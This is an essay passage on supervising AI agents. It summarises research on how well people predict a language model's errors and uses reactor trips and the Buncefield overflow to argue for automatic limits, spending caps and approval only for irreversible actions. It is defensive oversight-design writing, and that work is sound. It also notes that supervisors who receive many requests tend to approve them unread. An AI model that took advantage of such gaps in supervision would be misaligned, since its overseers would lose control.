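Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 90 of 100 attempts at a hard one. A program that predicts success on every easy run and failure on every hard run will be right 90% of the time. But it makes the same prediction for every run of a task, so it gives a supervisor no reason to stop one hard run rather than another. Likewise, a plant operator may know that start-ups are risky without knowing whether today's start-up is going wrong.

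### How well people predict an AI system's errors

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people can learn where a language model tends to fail. It investigates why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues to teach people such patterns did not make them more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help.

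They first checked whether there was anything to teach, using two measures. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in a group of questions divided by the number of right ones. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

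Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them in a group of questions where it also gives 60 correct answers. The error ratio is 0.5 and the coverage is 30%. Someone who learned the pattern perfectly and never used the model on those questions would avoid 30 errors but give up 60 correct answers, and the other 70 errors would remain.

On 4,900 school mathematics problems, the older model GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups worth teaching, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The better model, GPT-4o, had one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it would have no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. This is partly because the threshold is fixed, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will have fewer groups above it. Both models are also old now. Still, supervisors of a better model may have fewer errors to deal with but less chance of foreseeing each one.

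Automatic methods for finding the patterns gave mixed results, which may explain why the earlier teaching failed. Stringham and colleagues also measured success differently, by asking people to predict whether the model would get a question right. Teaching helped by this measure, although it had shown no benefit when researchers measured only how accurately people answered with the model's help.

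The two results are compatible, because better prediction improves outcomes only when the person has a better action available. A person may correctly predict that the model will get a question wrong but not know the answer either. Similarly, a reactor operator may foresee a runaway but have no emergency cooling to stop it.

A study of oversight should therefore measure prediction and outcome separately. It should also check whether people follow wrong advice less often than right advice, because someone who follows both equally provides no oversight. The experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025) was designed to make this second comparison, with people who knew that the model was usually right. People in these experiments judged separate questions, whereas an operator's job is closer to following an agent through a long task and deciding when to step in.

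### When to rely on a person and when on a limit

If people cannot foresee a problem in time, designers can help them see it sooner or stop relying on them to foresee it. The second option for the runaway reactor is an automatic trip, which starts the emergency cooling at a fixed temperature. A trip set at 15 °C above normal would act at about minute 9.5. The deviation would double once more during the cooling's dead time and peak at 30 °C, well below the limit of 40 °C. Even if it doubled every 4 minutes, it would peak at about 36 °C.

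The trip works without an estimate of the doubling time because an engineer has allowed for the plausible range beforehand. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that automatic protection should respond within half the process safety time, which gives a limit of 8.3 minutes here. The trip can meet this limit even with 5 minutes of dead time, whereas the operator takes 13 minutes.

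But the trip ruins the batch, so the designer could add an earlier warning, at 2 °C above normal, to give the operator a chance to save the batch with a milder correction. Suppose this correction also takes 8 minutes to notice, diagnose and make, and 5 more to work. The deviation would then reach about 12 °C, and the trip would not operate. With a warning only at 4 °C, the deviation would pass 15 °C before the correction took effect, and the trip would still ruin the batch. The earlier warning will produce more false alarms, but if the operator ignores a real one, the trip will still protect the reactor and only the batch will be lost.

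In this arrangement the operator's foresight improves production, but safety no longer depends on it. ONR expects something similar in nuclear plants, where operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically but should not be able to switch it off while the plant still needs it.

The case for keeping people involved is that automatic protection can fail too, and handles only faults that someone foresaw. Akintoye and Harrow describe how a level sensor failed at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, so the high-level alarm stayed silent while a tank filled. An independent switch should have shut off the flow, but it also failed, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion. In principle, someone who knew the tank's free space and the filling rate could have worked out, without either instrument, when it would be full.

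People are therefore most useful against slow, unfamiliar faults, provided they can see the remaining margin and have time to think. Fast faults that engineers understand are better left to automatic protection. People and automatic protection may both be inadequate against a fast fault that nobody has foreseen, so the best defence is to limit the damage the process can do, for example by keeping less material in the reactor.

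Agents need limits of this last kind more than most plants do, because their supervisors know less about how they fail. An agent that can spend at most £200 without approval can lose at most £200 that way, even if nobody is watching and nobody predicted the mistake. Requiring approval for every action would be safer still if the supervisor read every request, but a supervisor who receives 300 a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably start approving them without reading. Requiring approval only for the few irreversible actions gives the supervisor time to work out what each one will do.
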